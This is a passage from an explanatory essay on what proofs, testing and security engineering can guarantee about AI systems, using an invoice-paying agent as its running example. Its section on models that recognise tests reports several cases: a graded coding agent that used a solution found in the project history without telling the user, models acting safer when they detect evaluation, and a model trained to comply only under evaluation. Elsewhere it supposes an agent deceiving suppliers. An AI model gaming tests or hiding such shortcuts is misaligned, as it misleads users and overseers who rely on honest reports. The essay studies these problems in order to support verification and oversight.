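Yao also proves that checking a system for safety is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that no known method is fast on every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Yao anticipates the objection that the hard cases may be rare, and replies that a capable, misaligned system will seek out the unusual inputs on which it can cause harm. This is a good reason to demand that a system be safe on every input, but the hard cases in the theorem are systems that are hard to check, and a system that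 faces a determined adversary can still be easy to check. The simple payment program, for example, has a short proof that covers every queue of invoices, including any that a fraudster might devise. Yao's reply is stronger if an untrusted AI writes the program, because the AI could deliberately make it hard to check, though the company can then refuse to run it.

### Programs built to be checked

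The main answer to the impossibility arguments is that an operator can refuse any program that is not written in a form that makes it easy to check. The operator therefore does not need to judge every program that anyone could write.

Pérez-Acle's admission theorem states when this works. Let *P* be the set of programs that the rule permits, *O* the programs that the operator needs to run, and *A* the programs that the gatekeeper admits. The gatekeeper does its job if

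*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*,

meaning that it admits everything the operator needs and nothing the rule forbids. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when there is some set *A* between *O* and *P* whose membership a procedure can always decide. The proof is almost immediate, because the gatekeeper itself is such a procedure. But the theorem makes clear that *P* can be undecidable without causing any trouble, as long as the operator does not need all of it.

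For the company, *A* could consist of programs that are just lists of payments to approved accounts. The checker compares each account number with the approved list. It rejects the Goldbach program for containing a search, so it does not need to determine whether the conjecture is true.

Engineers already use this approach. The Linux operating system lets users add small programs to its kernel only if its verifier can prove them safe. The Ethereum blockchain limits how much computation each transaction may use. In a scheme called proof-carrying code, every program must come with a proof that the recipient can check. Now that AI models can write long proofs cheaply, a company could require its agent to supply one with each program.

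Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, make a similar case for AI systems as a whole. They emphasise that alignment is undecidable for an *arbitrary* AI. They argue that developers can instead start with components that have proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties, and that developers should also ensure the system always stops.

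If a system always stops and its input has *L* bits, a checker can in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs. But a 125-character invoice has 1,000 bits, which gives about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs, too many to try. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. A "judge" program checks each output, and the system returns a harmless default in place of any output the judge rejects, however badly the AI model behaves.

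This guarantee depends on the quality of the judge. A judge that looks at each payment separately will approve both halves of a £9,000 bill that the agent has split to stay under a £5,000 limit. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), discusses a related problem with agents. Each call to a language model may be certain to stop, but software that calls the model in a loop may run forever. A limit on the total number of steps fixes this. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that such a limit makes alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned.

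Gumbau Mezquita objects that no procedure can certify a property for all possible finite machines at once, even though people can check any one of them. That is true, but the company needs a guarantee only for the machine it is using, and it can check any new version before switching to it.

Such a checker also rejects some good programs. Pérez-Acle measured how many in a complete set of tiny model programs with three to five states. The simplest safety rule, which admits only programs with no forbidden operation anywhere in them, accepted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, a rule against publishing anything accepted 35.3% of the compliant programs with three states and 10.9% of those with five. These rules are deliberately crude, and better ones accept more programs, but they require a more complicated checker, which must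 itself be checked.

Some tasks are also hard to express in a restricted form. A list of payments cannot express "keep looking for a cheaper supplier until you find one", so the company would have to set a time limit on the search or give the job to a person. These restrictions also apply only to the programs the agent submits. The agent itself is a trained network, and it wasn't built from parts chosen to be easy to check.

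## What can be guaranteed about a trained neural network?

A company can insist that its agent submit only simple programs, but the agent is still a trained network, containing billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. In one respect, the network is easier to analyse than ordinary software. A single pass through it is a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and simple switches, so it always stops, and the halting problem does not arise. Verification is still hard because there are so many operations and because it is difficult to state what they should achieve.

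Some researchers try to prove things about the network itself. Others leave it unverified and demand a proof about each thing it produces.

### Proving that small changes do not matter

Suppose the company uses a small network to read the amounts on scanned invoices. A speck of dust should not turn £5,000 into £9,000. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image network give a wrong answer, so this is a real worry, and it is also easy to state precisely. Let *x*₀ be a particular scan and *ε* a small tolerance. The network is *robust* at *x*₀ if it gives the same answer for every scan *x* with

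|*xᵢ* − *x*₀*ᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every brightness value *i*.

Testing cannot guarantee how a network will behave on every slightly altered version of an image, because there are too many to try. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and if each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ possible images. A verifier instead calculates limits on the network's output that hold for all of them.

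The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range. Take a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂.

ReLU, a function used in many neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose *x*₁ can be anything from 4 to 6, *x*₂ can be anything from 1 to 3, and the network gives the same answer whenever *y* is at least 1.

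The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 5 and 9, so *h*₁ does too. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between 1 and 5, and so does *h*₂. Then *y* is at least 5 − 5 = 0 and at most 9 − 1 = 8. This range is guaranteed to hold for every permitted input, but it is too wide to show that *y* is at least 1.

The property is true. Both neurons stay positive, so *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which lies between 2 and 6. The bound of 0 was too low because it combined the lowest *h*₁, which occurs only when *x*₁ is 4, with the highest *h*₂, which occurs only when *x*₁ is 6.

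In a deeper network, this error recurs at each further layer, where the incoming ranges are already too wide. The table shows what happens to the second neuron if every further layer takes the sum and difference of the two neurons before it.

| Layer | True range | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 0 to 8 |
| 4 | 4 to 12 | 0 to 22 |
| 6 | 8 to 24 | 0 to 58 |
| 10 | 32 to 96 | 0 to 398 |

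One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If *x*₁ lies between 4 and 5, interval arithmetic puts *y* between 1 and 7, and it gives the same result if *x*₁ lies between 5 and 6. Those two cases cover all the inputs, so *y* is always at least 1. But twenty such splits can produce a million cases. Better verifiers need fewer splits because they also track how each neuron depends on the inputs (here, that *y* = 2*x*₂).

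### How hard verification can get

A verifier can also split the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU is on or off. With every ReLU fixed, the network is a linear formula, but *n* undecided neurons give 2*ⁿ* combinations. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which Großmann lists among the computational limits on verifying alignment. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network on the input that causes it, but, as with the safety check that Yao studied, no known method for determining whether a violation exists is fast in every case.

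Verifying a neural network is hard in general because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the puzzle is to make each of the variables *a*, *b*, *c* and so on true (1) or false (0) so that every condition on a list holds. For the condition "*a* or *b* or not *c*", a neuron can compute ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − (1 − *c*)), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Two more neurons for each variable can detect values between 0 and 1. Proving that the network can never output "no conditions failed" then means proving that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would be fast on every such puzzle, and people have searched for a method that is for half a century without finding one.

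The worst case is far worse for the transformers behind today's language models. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied a simplified kind in which each position in a text draws on exactly one other position instead of a weighted mixture. They showed that deciding whether such a transformer answers "yes" to at least one text, of any length, is EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, every method that solves this problem must take doubly exponential time on some transformers, roughly 2 to the power 2*ᴺ* for a transformer of size *N*. For *N* = 5 that is about 4 billion, and for *N* = 10 it has 309 digits.

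The problem is hard because a fairly small transformer can count that high, so the shortest text for which it outputs "yes" may be that long. No real AI model will receive such a text. If inputs are limited to a million word fragments, a single run of the model can confirm a violation, and the problem becomes more like the one Katz and colleagues studied. The theorem therefore matters more for general methods that work on inputs of any length than for an operator whose agent has a fixed input limit.

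Worst-case difficulty is also a poor guide to typical difficulty. An annual competition for network verifiers includes 100 networks that encode logic puzzles with up to 100 variables. Trying every combination of values could take 2¹⁰⁰ runs, yet in 2026 the winning tool solved every puzzle.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of that competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. The winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Some of its results show the range of what verifiers can handle:

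| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Slight changes to one or more pixels leave the label alone | 18 of 18 proved |
| Two image transformers | 68,000 and 76,000 | Slight changes to every pixel leave the label alone | 123 of 200 proved |
| Power-grid planners | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predicted settings stay close to physical limits | 62 proved, 6 violated, 1 unsettled |
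| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 each | Ten rules about what to advise the pilot | 139 proved, 47 violated |
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone settles into stable flight | 68 proved, 12 violated |

The number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The third-placed tool proved 15 of the 18 properties of the largest network, but settled only 8 of the 80 problems about the smallest. The properties of the largest network involve slight changes to a few pixels, which leave most of its switches unchanged, whereas the problems about the smallest require stability across a whole region of speeds and angles.

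The collision-avoidance networks show how much verifiers have improved. When Katz and colleagues first checked them in 2017, a single property could take days, and some checks never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 problems, with a time limit of about two minutes per problem.

Verifiers are still far from being able to handle present AI models. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as the image classifier and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two image transformers. Those transformers are much closer to Kimi K2 in design than the classifier is, but the benchmark's makers had simplified them so that verifiers might succeed.

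Training a network to be easy to verify makes it less accurate. Ordinary networks label well over 95% of a standard set of small photographs correctly. One network in the 2026 competition labelled 85.4% correctly, and a verifier could prove it both correct and robust on 60.3%, with a tolerance of 2 steps out of 255. For a similar network trained for a tolerance of 8 steps, the figures were 57.7% and 34.6%.

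The verifiers are part of the trusted base, since the competition doesn't yet require them to produce proofs that an independent checker could confirm. Excluding one unfinished tool with a serious bug, the 2026 entrants gave 180 answers in the main track that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Other errors may have gone unnoticed. One tool reported proving all 200 properties of the image transformers, far more than the winner. It may have been right, since nobody found a counterexample, but it gave ten wrong answers on other networks.

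Computers round numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the machine the company runs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found inputs that violated a property on one kind of hardware but not on another, because the two kinds round numbers differently.

AI may help make verifiers faster and more trustworthy. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude write the code for the tool that came second in 2026. The work took about two months, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from the tool. But better verifiers would still need a property to verify.

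### Properties that nobody can state

One rule for the collision-avoidance networks is that they must never advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. People can write this rule as a formula because each network has only five inputs, which stand for quantities such as distance and speed. A language model's inputs are word fragments, and no input or labelled part of the network stands for "the supplier is lying", so a rule about a lying supplier can't be written in the same way.

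One part of the competition tries to get around this. It uses two small networks, each with about 4,000 parameters, to classify sentences. One of them identifies whether a user is asking if the chatbot is a robot. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generated many rewordings of a sentence, converted them all, and drew the smallest box that contained the results. The goal is to prove that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found violations in the other 662.

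Even a proof would apply only to the box, which may miss rewordings that nobody generated and includes points that correspond to no sentence. The language model that converts the sentences is much larger than the network under test, and the proof has to assume that its output is correct.

"Does not deceive" is much harder to express as a formula than "recognises this question". Suppose the invoice agent writes, "I have paid invoice 4417." Whether that is true depends on the bank's records. If it is false, whether the agent deceived anyone depends on what information its network had, how the network used that information, and perhaps what the reader was likely to conclude. A formula would need a variable for each of these. The network's inputs and weights do not supply those variables, even though a verifier can inspect every calculation the agent makes. Being able to verify a much larger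 network would not help, because there would still be no formula to check.

The company can state a narrower rule, that the agent must never report a payment unless the bank's log contains a confirmation. But then it does not need to prove anything about the network, since a few lines of ordinary code can check each report against the log.

### Proofs from understanding the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what computations a network has learned, may eventually supply some of the missing variables. If they found a pattern of activity that appears whenever a model treats a statement as false, they could specify that the model never asserts a statement while this pattern is present. They would still have to validate their interpretation of the pattern, as with any other specification.

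Understanding how a network works can also shorten proofs about it. Jason Gross and colleagues showed this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a list. You can prove how accurate such a network is by running it on every possible list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 16.8 million runs, and each extra number multiplies the work by 64. But if you know that the network gives the most attention to the largest number and copies it, you can avoid running every list by bounding how much the smaller numbers could affect the output.

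Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the part of each network that the explanation left out. It looked like small random errors, but a proof must cover the case where they all add up in the worst direction, so the bounds loosen for much the same reason as in interval arithmetic. In a model with a trillion parameters, the unexplained part would be very large.

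*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies its method to models as large as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method checks whether the predicted next word stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change slightly. At the largest tolerance, 0.002, it certified 40% of the examples. A change of that size is generally too small to turn one word into another, so the certificate covers hardly any texts besides the original. The method also widens its bounds by a safety factor of 2, chosen because a factor of 1.5 produced some wrong certificates and 2 produced none in 450 checks. Those checks are good experimental evidence that the certificates are correct, but they don't prove it.

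### Guaranteed Safe AI

If people cannot verify the network, they can try to verify what it proposes to do. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out the most ambitious version of this idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts. A *world model* is a formal model of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system's actions meet the specification if the world model is right.

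An AI system might, for example, set the output of power stations. The world model would contain the equations for how electricity flows through the grid, along with limits on how quickly demand can change. The safety specification would say that no cable may carry more than its rated load. Each time the AI proposes new settings, the verifier tries to prove that they keep every cable within its limit, however demand changes in the next ten minutes. The settings go to the power stations only if the proof succeeds. Otherwise, the grid falls back on a cautious routine that engineers have already verified. The AI can be a black box, or even hostile, because nothing it proposes takes effect without a proof.

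Engineers already do something similar on a small scale. Sasaki (2026) describes a sister competition to the network verifiers' one, where tools analyse a neural controller together with the machine it steers. The equations for the machine's motion serve as the world model, so a proof can cover where the machine ends up as well as the commands the network sends it.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed the larger idea with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme whose first director was Dalrymple. Its aim was to build a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI system's actions against a world model and a specification.

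Everything in this approach depends on the world model. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most *δ* if the world model is right. Then

chance of harm ≤ *δ* + chance that the world model is wrong.

If *δ* is one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, the guarantee still allows about a 1% chance of failure. More computing power or a better prover can reduce *δ*, but reducing the chance of an important omission requires more knowledge of the world.

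### Would the world model be good enough?

Critics of the approach doubt that anyone can build such models for the dangers that worry people most. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro suggested in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proofs could cover physical devices such as DNA synthesisers and drones. The critics reply that no such device comes with a proof today, although one that did would be worth a fortune. Engineers used formal methods on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but only to rule out bugs. By one estimate, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in a Mars mission. If half of all missions fail, perfect software would lower the failure rate to about 40%.

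Biology is harder to predict than a landing on Mars. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, someone would have to predict its effects inside a person, perhaps over years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, which was an impressive achievement at the time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Even a perfect simulator would need the body's starting state as input. Scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) to store a map of one millionth of a human brain, so a map of the whole brain would take about a million times as much.

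Supporters answer that they need only prove that a particular synthesiser cannot make certain known pathogens, not that arbitrary DNA is harmless. They would also design systems to be easy to check, as program verification does to get around the halting problem. This is a good answer, but it makes the guarantee narrower. A machine that refuses every sequence on a list will still make a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed, and a customer might order a listed one in several harmless-looking pieces.

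Supporters also point out that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that engineers have precise models of fluids, materials and circuits, some of which they are now translating into Lean. Sceptics accept the laws but reply that engineers rarely derive the behaviour of a bridge or a pipe from them. Engineers use approximations that suit one kind of problem, fit them to measurements, and add a generous margin for whatever they have left out. A proof can include the margin, but the evidence that the margin is large enough comes from experience.

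A proof about a chip's design also does not cover physical attacks, such as a thief opening the case and rewiring the chip. Supporters propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the chip's secret keys. These would make an attack harder, but the claim that they detect every kind of tampering is a claim about the physical world, and attackers will look for a kind the designers missed.

Supporters correctly predicted that AI would soon write difficult proofs cheaply, which it did by 2026. Their critics, who had argued that AI progress would not solve the problem in time, could also be right, because writing proofs about a world model is a different skill from finding out whether the model is true. AI systems may well help with that too, by designing experiments and analysing the results, but experiments on people and societies take time even when they are well designed.

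### Where proofs about the world are credible

Whether Guaranteed Safe AI can work depends largely on what the system acts on.

| What the AI system affects | How good is the world model? | What a proof could reasonably cover |
|---|---|---|
| Software on a known processor | Excellent, because engineers designed the processor and can test it millions of times | What the program does, whatever input it receives |
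| A power grid or an aircraft | Good in ordinary conditions, with sensors to measure the current state | Staying within physical limits, apart from faults and weather outside the model |
| DNA orders | Exact for the sequence, poor for its effects on a person | Refusing sequences on a list |
| What people believe or how they vote | None that could support a proof | Almost nothing about the effects |

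Even the guarantees in the top row are limited, because proving that a program won't harm the outside world is much harder than proving that it is protected from it. Suppose an agent sends an ordinary request to another company's server and triggers an unknown bug. To rule this out, the operator would need a formal model of every server the agent might contact, including its undiscovered bugs. The operator can limit which servers the agent can reach, but a proof about the agent's own code will not show that those servers can handle what it sends.

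The invoice agent falls under two of these rows. Its payments are entries in a bank's software, so the company could reasonably demand a proof that each one goes to an approved account and stays under the limit. But the agent also writes to suppliers, and it might persuade a struggling firm to accept late payment by exaggerating the company's own troubles. The proof would not prevent this, because the email moves no money and breaks no limit, and nobody has a formula that would rule it out.

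## How much reliability can testing establish?

A person who knows the company's accounts can usually recognise an exaggerated email, even though nobody has a formula for one. The company could have someone read 300 of the agent's emails to suppliers and count the exaggerations. If there were none, the company could calculate an upper limit on how often the agent exaggerates, without knowing what happens inside the network. It could not conclude that the agent never exaggerates.

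### The 3/n rule

Suppose the agent fails on each task with the same unknown probability *p*, whatever happens on the other tasks. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it exaggerated in 2% of its emails, the chance of finding 300 honest ones in a row would be about 0.2%, so a clean sample is strong evidence that the rate is lower than 2%. Statisticians usually set the limit at the rate that would produce a clean sample 5% of the time:

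(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 honest emails, this 95% upper limit is 1%. A single exaggeration among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tasks needed | Time at two million invoices a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Just over an hour |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Under a week |
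| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 18 months |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1,500 years |

The rule assumes that somebody would notice a failure. If the checkers overlook half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

Even at one failure per million tasks, an AI provider whose models carry out ten million tasks a day can expect ten failures daily. Großmann adds that one failure can affect many other systems if an AI system copies itself. Failures may also happen together, because every copy of a model has the same faults. The same provider could have no failures for 999 days and 10,000 on the next, and still average one per million tasks.

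### A billion hours without a failure

For systems that run continuously, engineers count hours instead of tasks. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

The requirement is not excessive. A system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Each aircraft has many such systems.

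Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), concluded that testing cannot measure reliability as high as one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. In their example of a flight system this reliable, testers would wait 1.1 million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Fixing the faults found in testing makes a program more reliable, but the remaining faults can take impractically long to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take more than 300,000 years.

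Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

They also calculate what a person with no other information should expect from a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another *t* hours is

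*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Greater confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the developer's record. But if a development method has succeeded in all ten previous projects, similar reasoning gives only an 11 in 12 chance that it will succeed in the next.

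Extremely reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were from years of use, whereas an operator wants to know how reliable a system is before turning it on. A proof can cover every input in advance, but it holds only under its assumptions.

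The invoice agent is easier to test than a flight computer. Butler and Finelli found that a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet their requirement if each test took a tenth of a second. A company can similarly speed up testing by running thousands of copies of an agent on old invoices at once. The company is more likely to run out of realistic invoices, or people to check the answers, than time.

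### Three programs instead of one

Engineers often install three copies of a critical part so that if one breaks, the system can rely on the two that still agree. *N-version programming* applies the idea to software. Separate teams each write their own version of a program from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most versions give.

If three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testers can show that a single version fails less than once in a million inputs, so using three versions seems to let them establish very high reliability with a feasible number of tests.

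Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

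Six of the versions never failed, and 23, including those six, succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is fine in pure mathematics but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, about half of the faults occurred in more than one version, and every shared fault appeared at both universities.

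Versions of a program can fail together even if no two programmers make the same mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version fails on a random half of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each version then fails once in 2,000 inputs. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in four million inputs, but they fail together once in 4,000.

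Voting would still have helped. A single version picked at random failed on about 700 inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a vote among three versions picked at random would have failed on about 37, because at least two of the three were wrong. If the versions had failed independently, that number would have been about 1. Knight and Leveson say only that redundancy may give less reliability than the theory predicts, and they caution that the result might not hold for other programs. To know how much voting helps, an operator must know how often versions fail together, but Butler and Finelli show that measuring this takes about as much testing as measuring the whole system directly.

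The experiment matters again because language models make it easy to produce extra versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many programs from one specification. Programs from one AI model come from the same training, so they may be less independent than programs written by students at two universities, who had different teachers.

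### What Waymo's record shows

Testing works much better for failures that are fairly common. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 |
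| Airbag opens in any vehicle | About 440 | About 80 |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |

The 82% reduction in injury crashes is far too large to be luck. The comparison involves some judgement, since Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

A claim about deaths is much weaker. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause about three deaths over Waymo's distance. Even if nobody at all had died in a crash with a Waymo car, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit at 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is barely below the human rate. One death would raise the limit to about 1.7. If the cars really had half the human death rate, it would take about a billion miles to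 show that they were safer. (The national figure is also only a rough guide, because it includes freeways and country roads.)

The large drop in serious crashes is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but fatal crashes may have different causes.

A good average can also hide a dangerous situation. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department had found "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 and the problem had continued despite corrective steps after similar incidents in May. Waymo then paused its freeway rides across the country.

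This is consistent with the crash figures. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, and a car that drives into a closed work zone without hitting anything is not counted as a crash. Even if the figures covered such situations, the average might barely change. Suppose a car has ten times the human rate of injury crashes on 1% of its miles and Waymo's present rate on the rest. It would still have 72% fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers.

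### Why AI models break the rule

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of the tasks the agent will face. Suppose the company tests its agent on 10,000 invoices, of which 100 are foreign, and finds no errors. The limit on the error rate is 0.03% for all invoices but 3% for foreign ones. If the company expands abroad and half its invoices become foreign, the overall limit rises to about 1.5%, although the agent has not changed.

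Fraudsters make the sample even less representative. An error that occurs on one ordinary invoice in a million may occur on every invoice from someone who has discovered how to cause it.

Updates also weaken the evidence. A processor that handles two million invoices a year and updates its model every month sees about 167,000 invoices between updates. Even a month without errors only establishes an upper limit of 1.8 errors per 100,000 invoices, and then the model changes. The company can repeat its old tests on the new version, but if the developers used those tests to improve it, success on them is weaker evidence about new invoices. Similarly, Waymo's 271 million miles are a record of the whole service, but the company has to approve each new software release before using it.

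### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Großmann describes research in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety tests. This suggests that recognising a test can make a model look safer than it is.

Current models provide similar evidence. Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (Hollander, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. During training on coding tasks, Anthropic found stronger internal signs that the model thought it was being evaluated than it found in normal use. In one case, a coding agent recognised that its task was graded, found a finished solution in the project's history, and used it without telling the user. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception.

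Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that behavioural tests cannot distinguish some aligned systems from misaligned ones. If two systems respond identically in every situation that a set of tests can produce, no method of scoring the results and no number of repetitions can tell them apart, even if only one is safe in other situations.

The theorem is almost true by definition, since it assumes that such a pair of systems exists, and it does not establish how common such pairs are. To show that one can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to comply when its prompt made clear that it was under evaluation, and to behave differently when the prompt only implied this. Santos-Grueiro does not present the model as evidence that ordinary training produces models like it.

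The difference need not involve scheming. In another of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half of the real ones do. An agent that needs the guardrails to find its way and an agent that takes a dangerous shortcut whenever they are missing both pass every test.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. If tests and real use were equally common and the best possible guesser could tell them apart only 55% of the time, the chance of any particular action could differ between them by at most 10 percentage points. Santos-Grueiro proves a similar bound using mutual information. But 10 points is a large gap for a payment agent, which might pay no forged invoices in tests and 10% of them in real use. To keep the gap to one in 100,000, the best guesser could be right at most 50.0005% of the time.

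The company can avoid much of this difficulty by auditing real payments. If it picks them at random after the agent has acted, the agent has no test to recognise, and the 3/*n* rule applies to the payments from that period. But any mistake the auditors find has already cost the company money, and an audit cannot show how the agent will respond to a situation that has not yet come up.

### Searching for gaps systematically

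Random samples contain few unusual cases, so chip designers also use *coverage-driven verification*. They list the features that could matter, generate many random tests, and check the results automatically. They record which combinations of features the tests have covered and direct new tests towards the gaps. Hollander, who helped develop the method, proposes using it to look for misaligned behaviour in AI systems.

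Hollander's main example is an imaginary medical AI. In training, a doctor was usually present for the severe cases, so the system learned to be careful when a doctor is present instead of when a case is severe. Ordinary tests might miss this because they contain few severe cases without a doctor. An engineer who lists severity and the doctor's presence as separate features will see the gap and test severe cases without a doctor.

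The method can cover many combinations with few tests. Twenty yes-or-no facts about an invoice have about a million combinations, but only 760 combinations of two facts and their values, such as "foreign currency" with "new bank account". Eight carefully chosen invoices can include all 760, so the company has checked every pair if the agent handles those eight correctly. If the agent instead handled eight random invoices correctly, the upper limit on its failure rate would still be 31%. Coverage helps find faults but does not measure how often they will occur, because the tests deliberately include more unusual cases than real use does.

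Coverage also measures only the features that someone thought to list. Hollander describes a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a road crossing. Nobody had thought to test whether a robot could cause danger by doing nothing.

Hollander argues that many alignment failures resemble ordinary bugs, which engineers can find with random tests and then fix. Such tests can even catch a model that hides its misbehaviour only where it expects someone to check. Hollander concedes that they do not work on a model that behaves well whenever it thinks it is being evaluated, and is much less confident that they can help with strategic deception.

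This makes it hard to interpret a long period in which testers find nothing new. The remaining risk may be acceptable, the tests may have stopped exploring new situations, or an advanced model may have learned to adapt to the tests. Hollander suggests comparing how saved earlier versions of the model behave in tests and elsewhere, to see whether the gap grows during training. This could reveal gradually learned deception in versions of the model that were still clumsy at it. It would not make the finished model safe to use, so Hollander still recommends monitoring and containing it.

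## What does security engineering offer when software cannot be fully trusted?

For more than fifty years, security engineers have contained software without knowing what it will try to do. They assume that a program may be faulty or hostile, and they limit what it can do. The company would therefore ask how much harm its invoice agent could do with the access it has, whatever the agent's goal.

### A checkpoint for every request

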